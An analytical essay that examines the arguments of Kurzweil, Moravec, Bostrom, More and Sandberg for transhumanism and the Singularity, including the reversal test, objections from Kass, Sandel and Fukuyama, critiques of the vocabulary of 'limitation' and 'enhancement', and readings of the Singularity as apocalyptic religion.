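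Kurzweil also writes that the next twenty years of progress after 2000 will take fourteen calendar years, and the twenty after that only seven. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, a critical essay, continues the sequence by halving. After fifteen steps, about 27 years on, each batch of progress takes roughly eight hours, which the essay rightly treats as absurd. But a rate of progress that doubles every ten years does not imply endless halving. With continuous growth, successive batches of twenty years take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 calendar years, so the intervals shrink more and more slowly.

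A more recent figure does not fit the ten-year doubling. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a 2024 summary of his book, Kurzweil predicts 175 years of progress in the next ten, whereas doubling once a decade would give between 14 and 20. The new figure is close to 181, the factor by which computing power per dollar grows in ten years if it doubles every sixteen months. If that is its source, Kurzweil has switched from measuring progress in general to measuring computing power per dollar.

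The totals therefore mean little until someone defines what a year of progress measures. Kurzweil refers to the rate of "paradigm shifts", so one year of progress might be the number of paradigm shifts in 2000. Anyone counting them would have to decide what qualifies, and whether the printing press and the mobile phone count equally. Kurzweil's usual evidence is how quickly people adopt inventions. The printing press took about a century to spread widely, and the World Wide Web took about a decade. But adoption times measure only how fast inventions spread, not how many there are or how much each one changes.

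Progress is much slower when measured by income. Kurzweil told Science Friday that income per person in the United States is ten times what it was a hundred years ago. At that pace, income doubles about every thirty years, and a century brings about 390 years of progress at the starting rate. That is far below 20,000, although income may understate what technology has done, since money cannot capture everything that a vaccine or a search engine is worth.

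*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, defines progress as advances in knowledge, understanding or well-being. It would be strange for progress in this sense to double every ten years, because each decade would have to bring as much as all earlier history. The ten years from 1992 to 2002, for example, would equal the million years before them.

Kurzweil's partial answer is that the acceleration is itself accelerating, so doublings took longer in the distant past, which therefore contributed more than the blog post allows. This does not help with the twentieth century, where his own total of twenty years matches ten-year doublings throughout. By that calculation, the 1990s brought as much progress as the previous nine decades, which included the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer.

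### How the merger would work

Kurzweil expects the merger to happen inside the brain. He predicts that in the late 2030s, robots the size of red blood cells will enter it through the capillaries. They will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in higher thought, to simulated neurons in the cloud, much as a phone connects to distant computers today. He expects the extra layers to make thinking more abstract as well as faster. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of his 2024 book, describes this as the brain's first evolutionary leap since the cortex began expanding two million years ago.

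The engineering is the least developed part of the account. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) criticizes Kurzweil for giving little of the science behind the medical robots he expects to repair organs and delay ageing. The link to the brain needs machines just as small, which would also have to exchange signals with living neurons.

Kurzweil gives a clearer reason for wanting the link. A skull has room for only about a hundred trillion connections between neurons, so the biological part of a person's intelligence has a fixed capacity, while the nonbiological part in the cloud can keep growing. If the two parts started out equal and the nonbiological part doubled every year, the biological part would supply less than a thousandth of the person's thinking after ten years and about a millionth after twenty. Kurzweil accepts this and predicts that the nonbiological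 part will predominate.

He reassures people who dislike the idea by comparing it to the phone. In 2005 few people expected to carry one everywhere, and now hardly anyone goes out without one. He told Science Friday that thinking with the cloud will "feel the same", except that answers will arrive without typing. But in his summary of the book he compares the change to a deaf person hearing a symphony for the first time, and says it will expand consciousness in ways people can barely imagine. He could mean that only the early links will feel familiar, in which case the comparison with phones supports only those.

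### Why Kurzweil calls the result human

Kurzweil insists that machines will be human even when they are not biological. He argues partly from descent, because humans will build the new intelligence and model it on the brain. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) also describes people bringing their own knowledge, skills and quirks of personality into the merger with machines. If a particular person's memories and character do carry over, there is a good case for calling the result human. Descent alone is a much weaker reason, since people descend from single-celled organisms but are not single-celled organisms themselves.

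His other reason is his definition of being human. When asked what will remain human after the Singularity, he replies that "ours is the species that inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach". On this definition, the merger cannot make people less human, because being human means exceeding limits. A machine that seeks to exceed its limits would seem to count as human too.

Kurzweil's definition of humanity reflects things people have really done, such as building telescopes, crossing oceans and inventing writing. But people have also buried their dead, told stories and looked after children who were not their own, and someone who defined humanity by those habits would ask different questions about the merger with technology. The definition also fits some people badly, such as a monk who wants nothing beyond his monastery but is as human as an inventor. Kurzweil adds that the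 future civilisation will be "more exemplary" of what is human than the present one, which can mean either more typical or more admirable. His definition shows at most that it will be more typical, but people would have a reason to want the change only if it were more admirable.

His other descriptions also imply judgements. He calls present bodies "version 1.0", a label software makers give to a first release they expect to replace. He writes that machines can pool their memories, become one and then separate again. Humans call this falling in love, he adds, but their ability to do it is "fleeting and unreliable". A couple who value each other's company because they are two different people would not see this merging as a better version of what they have.

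Kurzweil both assumes and argues that the change will be valuable. In *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, Honigmann (2024) asks whether the Singularity will happen, whether it will happen on Kurzweil's timescale, and whether the world will be better for it. Kurzweil answers yes to all three. He bases the third answer on the claim that technology has improved life over the long run, with literacy rising and fewer babies dying around birth, for example. Honigmann thinks he is too quick to dismiss the people who lose their livelihoods along the way. Kurzweil also writes that the Singularity will amplify people's destructive inclinations, and that human survival is in doubt if they fail to handle the dangers.

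The historical record is a fair reason for optimism about technology in general, but it is weaker evidence about the merger with machines. Parents already wanted their babies to live before medicine made it more likely, whereas the merger would change the people who have such desires. Kurzweil promises that they will become "smarter, funnier, sexier, more creative", but the falling price of computation is no reason to expect them to be funnier.

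### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, shares much of Kurzweil's forecast but, unlike Kurzweil, expects people to raise the new intelligence like a child rather than become it. His 1988 book *Mind Children* also predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. In *Robot* (1999), in a passage that Kurzweil quotes, he describes the robots of the 2040s as humanity's "evolutionary heirs", which will grow from people, learn their skills and share their goals and values. He calls them "children of our minds".

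The difference matters most to the individual. If Kurzweil is right and the merger works, a violinist who is seventy when the machines arrive may go on playing for centuries with a mind far larger than her present one. If Moravec is right, robots may inherit her technique and her love of Bach, and she may still die at ninety. The difference would matter to her even if a historian of music saw little to distinguish the two futures.

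Moravec uses the language of family to argue that the future he forecasts is desirable. Parents generally hope their children will surpass them, and many accept their own deaths more easily because their children will live on. If robots are humanity's children, people have reason to welcome them. But parents do not love their children merely because they are capable and came after them. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the prediction that robots will share human goals and values, which greater intelligence alone does not ensure. It also depends on the unstated premise that what matters is for skills and values to continue, whether or not any human beings do. Kurzweil's hopes rest instead on the premise that people living now should be able to take part.

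Kurzweil does not always keep the two pictures separate. In his 2008 article he writes that people will merge with their technology, but also that computers will soon exceed the intelligence of their creators and design their own successors. He then asks how a brain enhanced a millionfold by implants differs from a machine that engineers have copied from a brain and expanded. The two may have the same abilities, but the enhanced brain belongs to someone who was alive before the change, which may not be true of the machine.

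People who decline to merge would live among heirs in Moravec's sense. Kurzweil expects superhuman intelligence to treat them with reverence and meet their needs with a trivial part of its power. In an imaginary conversation in his 2005 book, a woman named Molly objects that being a "revered pet" is not what she had in mind. A machine intelligence from 2048 assures her that nothing will be lost, and Kurzweil, also a participant, compares the care she can expect to current efforts to save the rain forest, which she does not find comforting. Kurzweil's better argument is that all life on earth uses less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so a superhuman civilisation could keep it using almost none of its resources. Such a civilisation would have one less reason to get rid of unenhanced people, but the argument does not explain why it would look after them.

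## The ethical case for going beyond human limits

Kurzweil seldom argues for enhancement apart from his forecast, but other transhumanists do. They think people should be free to go far beyond present human capacities because the results could be extremely good, whether or not history is heading that way. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) is the clearest short statement of this view.

### Exploring other ways of living

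Chimpanzees cannot grasp human ambitions or philosophy, and Bostrom suspects that people are just as badly placed to imagine the concerns of a posthuman. Human lives make up a tiny part of the range of lives that physics permits, and some of the rest may be extremely valuable. If Beethoven and Goethe were still alive and healthy, he suggests, they might have turned into "rigid old grumps", but they might also have reached a maturity that people today can barely imagine. He concludes that since nobody can rule this out, people have a reason to develop the means to find out.

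His core value is therefore the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living. This is fairly modest, since it does not imply that every posthuman life would be better than a human one, or that anyone has to try posthuman living.

Bostrom argues that posthuman values could already belong to people alive now, even if they are remote from the values those people recognize today. People could then pursue them without giving up their own ideals. He relies on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for a person if and only if that person would want to want it, once perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. For example, a man who has heard only advertising jingles may have no wish to acquire a taste for string quartets. If he would want that taste once he fully knew the music, then on Lewis's theory it is already a value for him.

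The argument gives people a reason to investigate the unexplored range of lives, but that range presumably also includes lives far worse than any human one, such as those of minds capable of pain that no human could feel. Ignorance of what it contains is therefore not enough reason to enter it. The ability to take small steps and turn back might justify trying, and Bostrom does call for "careful, incremental exploration", but his case is weaker for irreversible changes. Lewis's theory has a similar weakness in practice, because people cannot become fully acquainted with a posthuman pleasure until they have the faculties for it, and by then the change may have altered what they want.

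Bostrom sets three conditions for the project. The first is global security, above all avoiding any disaster that would destroy intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential. The others are technological progress and wide access, ideally giving everyone the chance to become posthuman. About 150,000 people die every day without that chance, which he takes as a reason to move quickly, other things being equal. Speed could easily conflict with security, but security would then take priority because he calls it non-negotiable.

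He also imagines someone painlessly killing everyone on earth and replacing them with six billion similar people. He argues that this would be monstrous, and that for the same reason posthumans should not simply replace the people who exist now. Moravec's hope that robots will inherit the earth would not satisfy him.

### Morphological freedom

People disagree about what would improve them, so Bostrom leaves the decision to individuals, and cites the eugenics movement as a warning against leaving it to anyone else. Transhumanists call this liberty "morphological freedom", a term More was using by 1993. Sandberg, in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, defines it as a right to modify one's body, or not to, as one wishes. He derives it from the more familiar rights to life and liberty. The first implies a right to one's own body and the second protects one's actions,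 so together they protect what people do to their own bodies.

One of Sandberg's examples is Todd Huffman, who implanted a magnet in a fingertip and could then feel the fields around motors and electric cables. In Sandberg's view, Huffman was free to do this and other people had a duty not to stop him, but nobody had a duty to pay for the magnet. Morphological freedom therefore does not provide the wide access that Bostrom wants. A woman who cannot afford a treatment has the same right to it as a millionaire, but she still cannot get it.

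Sandberg admits that the limits of the right depend on what justifies it. If it is justified by people's interests, it will not normally cover someone who wants to become permanently less intelligent. If it is justified by autonomy, it will not cover changes that destroy autonomy. Either way, setting the limits requires a view about what is good for people, which the right had seemed to leave to each person.

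Sandberg contrasts morphological freedom, which protects people who prefer to stay as they are, with a supposed duty to approach posthumanity, an idea he finds in Teilhard and Kurzweil. If humanity has a goal it must reach, the freedom to experiment matters only as a way of finding out how to reach it, and anyone who chooses not to change is failing the species.

More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* likewise describes progress as possible and desirable but not inevitable. His Principles of Extropy, first published in 1990, include self-direction, an open society, rational thinking and "perpetual progress", which means seeking more intelligence, more wisdom and an open-ended lifespan, and "growing in healthy directions without bound". He describes human nature as one point on an evolutionary pathway, but he wants people to reshape it in ways they judge valuable rather than take evolution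 as their standard.

### The bioconservative objections

Bioconservatives oppose radical enhancement because they want to protect human nature, dignity or equality. They range from the religious right to the secular left, according to *Transhumanism and Society* (Lilley, 2013). *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies to several of them.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 2002 that equal rights rest on an essential quality all human beings share, which he called "Factor X". Bostrom takes him to fear that if enhanced people lack this shared quality, then infants, disabled people or the unenhanced in general may lose the moral status they have now. Bostrom answers that some people can gain moral status without others losing it, as happened when Western societies extended it to men without property, women and non-white people. People of very unequal strength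 and talent already live under the same laws, and the tallest nine-tenths of the population do not gang up on the shortest tenth, though in principle they could.

This is a good answer to whether humans could treat posthumans as equals, but a weaker one to how posthumans would treat humans. Tall people are not much more powerful than short ones, and excluded groups won their rights partly because those in power needed or feared them. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, points out that Bostrom has elsewhere compared the gap between superintelligence and human intelligence to the gap between a human and a beetle. If personhood depends on "advanced" mental capacities, beings that far ahead might not count ours as advanced. Bostrom does say that anyone who creates so powerful a being must make sure it has humane inclinations, but its creators might not meet that obligation.

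Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, objects to enhancement on grounds of dignity. He writes that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might do so as well. He predicts that once people gain technical mastery over their own nature, they will end up like contented cows, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of dignity, a moral status that entitles someone to respect and a quality of excellence, and argues that posthumans could have both. He adds that the people in Huxley's novel are less than human because their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds. In response to the idea that we should respect what nature has given us, he points out that this includes cancer, dementia and the human tendency to murder, rape and torture.

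These replies refute the claim that degradation is inevitable, and they show that being natural does not make something good. But Bostrom expects posthumans to be able to control their own emotions, and a person with a superb memory and a brilliant mind could still set their mood to permanent contentment and stop wanting anything difficult. Bostrom answers this worry by saying that some people already waste their lives, and that education and persuasion are better remedies than a ban. That may be the right policy, but it does not show that such a life would have dignity in the sense of excellence. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* complains that the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, whose account of dignity Bostrom later drew on, had warned against just the kind of posthuman world that Bostrom imagines.

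The political philosopher Michael Sandel regards life as a gift and thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden", accepting children as they come. He objects to the attitude of parents who design their children, even if nothing goes wrong. Bostrom does not discuss Sandel in his paper, but his nearest reply is the one he gives to Kass, that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned and people are wise to refuse those. Sandel can agree that people should refuse malaria, however, without agreeing that parents should select for musical talent.

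Bostrom's replies to the philosophers Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas are more useful here. Both feared that a designed child would be less free. Bostrom answers that she would have as much choice over her life as if her genes had been left to chance, and possibly more, since health and talent open up more paths than they close. He adds that some people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer badly on learning of their origin. These replies address harm to the child. Sandel is also concerned about the parent, such as a father who paid for his daughter's gift for the piano and cannot forgive her for giving it up.

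### The reversal test

Some otherwise different objections to enhancement may have a common cause. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggest that it is often "status quo bias", an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. The researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and under 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58 per cent chose to keep their unreliable service, and under 6 per cent wanted to switch to the reliable one.

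The reversal test is a way of detecting this bias. Suppose a safe and affordable treatment would make everyone somewhat more intelligent, and a critic thinks the overall consequences would be bad because people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask the critic whether it would then be good to make everyone somewhat less intelligent. Most critics will say no, and must then explain why a small change in either direction would make things worse. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect that they prefer the present level of intelligence because it is the status quo.

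A simple mathematical argument shows why the burden of proof falls on the critic. Let *V*(*x*) be how good things are overall when average intelligence is *x*, and let *x*₀ be today's level. If *V* is a smooth curve, a small change ε in intelligence changes *V* by about ε*V*′(*x*₀). Unless *V*′(*x*₀) is exactly zero, a small enough change in one direction or the other must be an improvement. Most points on a curve are not peaks, although today's level could be one.

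Critics can sometimes explain why a trait is best left as it is. Natural selection has probably made the human heart close to the best size for the body, because people with badly proportioned hearts would have died young. Bostrom and Ord do not think the same holds for intelligence. Larger brains used to require scarce food and make childbirth more dangerous, but many people now have plenty to eat and access to caesarean sections. Evolution also favours traits that help people leave descendants, whether or not those traits help them live well.

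Bostrom and Ord take a real example from *Beyond Therapy*, a report from the US President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and even wondered whether people already live too long. It then said that it did not want shorter lives, but did not consider the present average ideal either. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would be worse, it should give readers an argument for that view.

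Critics can also object that the harm done by changing our level of intelligence would outweigh the benefit, even if a different level would be better. Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, partly to deal with this objection. In this thought experiment, a chemical gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems right to use it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. Hardly anyone would want to add more of the chemical to prevent this. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, despite the disruption that follows, it should also be good to raise it in a world where the accident never happened.

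The example is ingenious, but it persuades partly because it involves poison. People may refuse to add the poison because they object to damaging anyone's brain, whatever level of intelligence they think best. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two cases may differ for someone who thinks the distinction between acting and allowing matters, and they claim only that the consequences are much the same.

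### Where the test stops helping

The test does not favour every enhancement. If a treatment made everyone four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit. Making everyone shorter would be just as wasteful. Someone who rejects both changes can easily pass the test by pointing to these transition costs.

Goods that depend on rank work in a similar way. The philosopher Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, asks what the status of Eton and Oxford would be if everybody could go there. If intelligence were useful only for beating other applicants to a job, raising or lowering everyone's intelligence equally would cost money and leave the same people with the same jobs. Bostrom and Ord reply that intelligence also helps people cure diseases and solve scientific problems, which benefits even those who rank last. This reply is convincing for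 intelligence in general, but less so for an enhancement that mainly helps people pass examinations. In *Human genetic enhancements*, Bostrom (2003) would discourage enhancements that bring only an advantage over others.

The test also deals only with consequences, so it can fail to address objections based on rights or attitudes. Sandel's objection withstands the test even when it is applied to his own concern, parental control, because he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like and should have less. Bostrom and Ord concede that his view may pass the test. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they recognise, and that they overlooked a way of meeting its burden of proof.

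For transhumanism, the most important limit of the reversal test concerns the size of the change. Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to include a peak in value. Suppose that the total value at level *x* is *V*(*x*) = *x*(300 − *x*) and that today's level is 100. The total is 20,000 today, 20,900 at a level of 110, and only 12,500 at a level of 250. A critic would be wrong to oppose an increase to 110 but right to oppose an increase to 250. The test therefore supports modest enhancement much better than it supports becoming posthuman.

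### Transhumanists who doubted the Singularity

None of these arguments requires a Singularity. If a safe treatment for ageing would be good, it would be good whether it took thirty years to develop or three hundred. Only the urgency depends on the timetable, since Bostrom hopes the benefits will come "preferably within our lifetime". He also says transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism".

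Several people in the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised were enthusiastic about enhancement but sceptical about Vinge's forecast. Max More had no doubt that machines would eventually reach human-level intelligence, but he questioned whether much greater intelligence would follow quickly, since human scientists had not produced anything smarter than themselves. He argued that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote, though he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself if he lived long enough.

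Hanson thought that engineers would make the easiest improvements to intelligence first, so each further step would be harder. In a separate paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) estimated from historical trends that the world economy might switch to much faster growth in about a century and a half, more than a hundred years later than Vinge expected. Alexander Chislenko, another Extropian, no longer believed in a single moment of transformation. He compared simple extrapolation to once calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. When *Extropy Online* published the discussion that November, Chislenko called the idea "highly controversial" in *Singularity Discussion in Extropy Online* (1998).

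Bostrom, by contrast, took superintelligence seriously but rejected the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world after it. He argued that its makers would give it their own values unless they made a serious mistake, so anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. On this view, greater intelligence does not bring better aims, and people have to decide which aims are worth having before they build a superintelligence.

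### What remains undefended

Bostrom ends *Transhumanist Values* with a table of values, and More publishes his as a list of principles, so both state at least some of their value premises openly. But listing a value does not justify it, and More reports that transhumanists disagree more about the basis of their values than about basic metaphysics.

More's principles include the phrase "without bound". Most people would like more health and more time, but that does not mean they would always want more. A woman might hope for 120 good years and then feel that her life was complete, and the principle of perpetual progress gives her no reason to think she is mistaken. A few transhumanists, including Émile Torres in 2009, have also questioned the principle.

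The appeal to individual choice also assumes that people who decline enhancement can live as they did before. As with Heylighen's global brain, they may be free to refuse it and still lose their jobs to people who accept it. Bostrom allows restrictions where one person's choice substantially affects others, but he does not say whether this kind of competition counts as such an effect.

The largest gap is between the changes these arguments support and the ones transhumanists hope for. Bostrom is persuasive that a person could gain many healthy years and a better memory and still be the same person, much as people remain the same person after an education. But his ideal is a being whose life present humans may be unable to imagine, and he grants that someone might not remain the same person through so great a change. He adds that people can value things other than their own survival. Bostrom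 and the philosopher Nicholas Agar disagree about whether people would have good reason to want this change for themselves, a separate question that Bostrom takes up in "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up".

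## The objection that "limitation" and "enhancement" already contain the verdict

Some critics object to the vocabulary of enhancement, whereas Kass and Sandel object to what enhancement might do to people or to their attitudes. These critics argue that when a writer calls slow thinking a "limitation" and faster thinking an "enhancement", readers who accept the words have agreed that faster is better before anyone has given them a reason. Some of them favour enhancement, so their objection is not a disguised defence of human nature.

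### The argument step by step

The typical argument runs as follows, with X standing for a capacity such as memory or speed of thought.

1. Technology will raise X far above its present human level.
2. The present level of X is a limitation.
3. Removing a limitation is an improvement.
4. Therefore the change is desirable.

"Limitation" has two meanings. In the neutral sense, it is any upper bound on what someone can do. The present level of human memory is a limitation in this sense, but removing such a bound is not always an improvement. Human hearing stops at about 20,000 hertz, and someone who could hear higher sounds might gain little except the ability to hear phone chargers whine. In the evaluative sense, a limitation is a bound that people would be better off without. Removing one is an improvement almost by definition, but someone has to show that the present level of memory is a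 limitation of this kind. The argument persuades readers who take the word neutrally when they check the facts and evaluatively when they draw the conclusion, so that only the prediction about technology seems to need evidence.

The hidden value premise is that people would be better off with far more of X than they have now. Once an author states it, the word "limitation" becomes unnecessary, because the prediction and the value premise support the conclusion without it. (They support it only if the change does not cost too much, which is a further question.)

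"Enhancement" can also mean either raising a capacity or making a life go better, which makes it easy to confuse the two. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller gives an example in the *Introduction* to *Better Humans?* (2013). In 1998 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, asked why we shouldn't make better human beings if we knew how to do it by adding genes. Watson took for granted that we know what a better human being is and lack only the technique. Nobody can sensibly object to the proposal as he worded it, since it can hardly be wrong to make something better.

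### The sea squirt

Émile Torres, now a prominent critic of transhumanism, made the objection from inside the movement in *What are ‘biological limitations’ anyway?* (2010), written under the name Phil Torres. The sea squirt is a marine animal that swims as a larva, then attaches to a rock and digests most of its brain. Humans cannot do this, but hardly anyone considers the inability a limitation. Torres concludes that an inability counts as a limitation only relative to a set of values. Calling a height of five feet a limitation, for example, adds a complaint to a report of fact. A basketball player might have reason to make that complaint, but a jockey would not.

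Transhumanists can easily answer the sea squirt example by pointing out that nobody wants to eat their own brain and most people want to go on living. This answer works less well for other supposed limitations that Torres found in transhumanist writing, such as the inability to visualise a 200-dimensional hypersphere or to read every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall. Few people have ever wanted to do either, so if these are limitations, it can't be because they frustrate people's wishes.

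In a footnote, Torres sets aside the case of a giraffe whose neck is too short to reach the leaves of a tall tree, but the case shows how a limitation can be a matter of fact. If the giraffe is trying to reach the leaves, its neck limits it, whatever anyone else values. A poor memory likewise limits a man who is trying to learn Mandarin. Transhumanists can therefore speak of limitations without assuming what they need to prove, so long as they name the aim. The choice of aims depends on values, but that does not make it arbitrary. Torres points out that a claim can be both evaluative and objective, as some philosophers believe moral claims are, and asks only that transhumanists give reasons for their values.

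A weaker version of the objection appeals to what people have achieved without enhancement. *The discipline and the normative deficit*, the opening chapter of a book on posthumanism, asks why short lives and limited intellects count as shortcomings when people who had them survived, produced the Sistine Chapel and advanced civil rights. But people can do great things in spite of a handicap, and Michelangelo would presumably have painted at least as well with healthier eyes.

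### Wanting what machines are good at

Torres suspects that many transhumanist values come from technology itself, and borrows the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea of "reverse adaptation", which *Autonomous Technology* (1977) defines as people changing their aims to suit the tools they already have. Winner thinks that in a society that runs on large technical systems, people rarely start with an aim, choose a tool to serve it, and judge the result by that aim, as they usually suppose they do. People who spend their working days meeting standards of speed, efficiency and measurable output start to apply them to leisure, learning and conversation.

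One of his examples is the fashion for speed-reading courses, which promised more words per minute and better comprehension. Nietzsche advised readers to take a walk and think over what they had read, but someone who measures reading by words per minute must count that walk as lost time. Another example is the computer-marked examination. It can test only what students can show by pencilling in squares, so schools neglect writing, and eventually the test changes what people mean by a good education.

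Winner argues that needs shaped by technology are not independent of the systems that supply them, so the fact that people have these needs is poor evidence that the systems serve people well. He does not claim that machines have taken control, or that the needs are false. A man who says he must have an automatic garage door really does want one.

Speed is the capacity that best fits this diagnosis. Only someone who had seen an electronic circuit would think to complain, as Kurzweil does, that the brain's signals are slow. Thinking faster would clearly help a surgeon whose patient starts to bleed, but it would do less for someone listening to a string quartet. And if a woman's thoughts ran a million times faster than her husband's, a two-second pause before he answered her would seem to last about 23 days. She might be able to slow down for him, but then she would benefit from controlling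 her speed rather than from having as much of it as possible.

Memory fits the diagnosis only in part. The wish for a better memory does not come from machines, since Greek and Roman orators trained theirs long before computers existed. But the ideal of perfect recall seems closer to a standard for computers, because losing files is a fault in a storage device, while forgetting most of an ordinary day is not a fault in a person. In *Cognitive Enhancement – To What End?*, Hauskeller cites neuropsychologist Alexander Luria's study of a man with an almost unlimited memory and warns that such a memory can interfere with abstract thought and social life.

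The example Torres examines most closely is the complaint that love is unreliable. Someone might want more reliable love because it would spare people traumatic break-ups. Reliability then serves happiness, and technology is only a means. Someone else might reason that people are a kind of machine and should therefore be as reliable as other machines. The standard itself then comes from technology. The two reasons also recommend different things. People promised to stay together in sickness and in health well before the industrial age, so a couple who want help keeping that promise are not imitating machines. A husband who could not stop loving his wife whatever she did would be even more reliable, but she might reasonably wonder whether his love had anything to do with her.

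Reverse adaptation explains where a value may have come from, not whether it is good. Torres accepts this and says that values of technological origin are fine if they serve human goals. The diagnosis is also hard to test, since someone who wants a better memory for good reasons and someone who wants to match a hard disk will ask for much the same thing. A rough test is to check whether a writer's list of enhancements leaves out qualities that machines have traditionally lacked. By that measure, Kurzweil's emphasis on speed, storage and computing power looks suspicious, although he also promises that people will be funnier. The charge fits More and Bostrom less well, because More's principles include wisdom and Bostrom wants richer emotional lives as well as better memories.

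### Better at what, and for whom?

Hauskeller raises the same problem with "better human". In *Cognitive Enhancement* he compares humans with cars. If cars had a single purpose, such as travelling as fast as possible, the faster of two cars would be the better one. But some buyers want safety and others economy, so they disagree about which car is better. He thinks people are even less likely to agree about what makes a better human, because humans, unlike cars, have no designers who gave them purposes.

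Suppose Clara scores 9 for memory and 4 for patience, while Dan scores 5 and 7. Give memory a weight of *w* and patience a weight of 1 − *w*. Clara's total is 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and Dan's is 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*), so Clara's is higher only if *w* is greater than 3/7. Choosing *w* is a value judgement, and we can't settle it by measuring Clara and Dan or by forecasting that memory will improve.

The problem disappears if a treatment improves memory and changes nothing else, because Clara's total then rises under any weighting that gives memory some value. Hauskeller doubts that enhancements will often work this way. Making people more compassionate, for instance, might make them less cheerful, since they would notice more suffering. In his *Concluding remarks* he takes up a question from the anthropologist Franz Boas, who asked a century ago whether we want physical excellence, mental ability,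 creative power or artistic genius in people, and believed that we cannot have them all. Hauskeller adds that every step towards one ideal is also a decision about values, whether or not anyone notices making it.

In a review of *Better Humans?*, the philosopher Jonny Anomaly replies that thoughtful supporters of enhancement already ask these questions. He argues that trade-offs are a reason to weigh risks and benefits, as doctors do with any medicine, and that people may sensibly choose differently. One might want more motivation, and another a greater ability to relax. This is a fair answer to anyone who would reject enhancement because of its trade-offs. But Anomaly also concedes that nobody can call a change an enhancement without saying whose life it would improve and how.

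The same gap appears when the benefit is meant for society. Anton Vedder and Laura Klaming of Tilburg Law School proposed that magnetic stimulation of the brain could improve the memory of eyewitnesses "for the common good", because courts rely on their evidence. Hauskeller objects that what helps the police and the courts do their jobs is not always good for everyone, since the surveillance of all citizens would help them too. Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, makes a more political version of this complaint. Coaching that raises exam results at the expense of a critical and sociable temper plausibly enhances something, he writes, but to call it an enhancement without qualification is to pretend that people agree about what education is for. This pretence makes it harder for those who would lose by the change to say so.

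Hauskeller sometimes claims more than his argument supports, as when he writes that none of the many different lives people might lead is in itself better than any other. Disagreement about ideals doesn't imply that. If a drug reverses a woman's dementia, she is better off by her own standards and by almost anyone else's, even though nobody has settled what the best human being would be like. Saying that her life is now "better" is incomplete until we add "for her", but with that addition the claim may well be true.

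Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, is more sceptical about the long term. After examining the routes by which humans might become posthuman, he concludes that it is "close to impossible" to assess whether such a future is ethically desirable, partly because it is unclear which values we should use to judge it. If we judge posthuman lives by our present values, we may resemble a child who judges adulthood by the supply of sweets. But we do not know what posthuman values would be, and the change itself might have shaped them.

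This conclusion should trouble bioconservatives as well, since people who cannot tell whether a future is good have no basis for condemning it. We can still judge, without a theory of posthuman value, that a future of unrelieved agony would be terrible and that a cure for arthritis would be welcome. But judging becomes harder as the lives in question grow less like the ones we know, so it is hardest for the changes that Kurzweil and Bostrom find most exciting.

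### The Singularity as religion

Scholars of religion offer a rival account of where these values come from. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular books on robotics and AI: a sense of not belonging in the present world, the hope of a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He works out the parallel in detail in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), drawing mainly on Moravec and Kurzweil.

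| | Ancient apocalyptic belief | Moravec and Kurzweil, as Geraci reads them |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies are slow to learn, forgetful and mortal |
| What will put it right | God's plan | The evolution of technology |
| The world to come | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | Mechanical or virtual |
| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them |

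On this reading, mortality is a fault and technology brings salvation. Kurzweil has described the work as a "spiritual quest", and Geraci credits him for being honest about this. The parallel is closest where writers expect people to copy their minds into computers. It is weaker where people keep their bodies and add machines to their brains, as the engineer Kevin Warwick expects, because they are then improving the body rather than escaping it.

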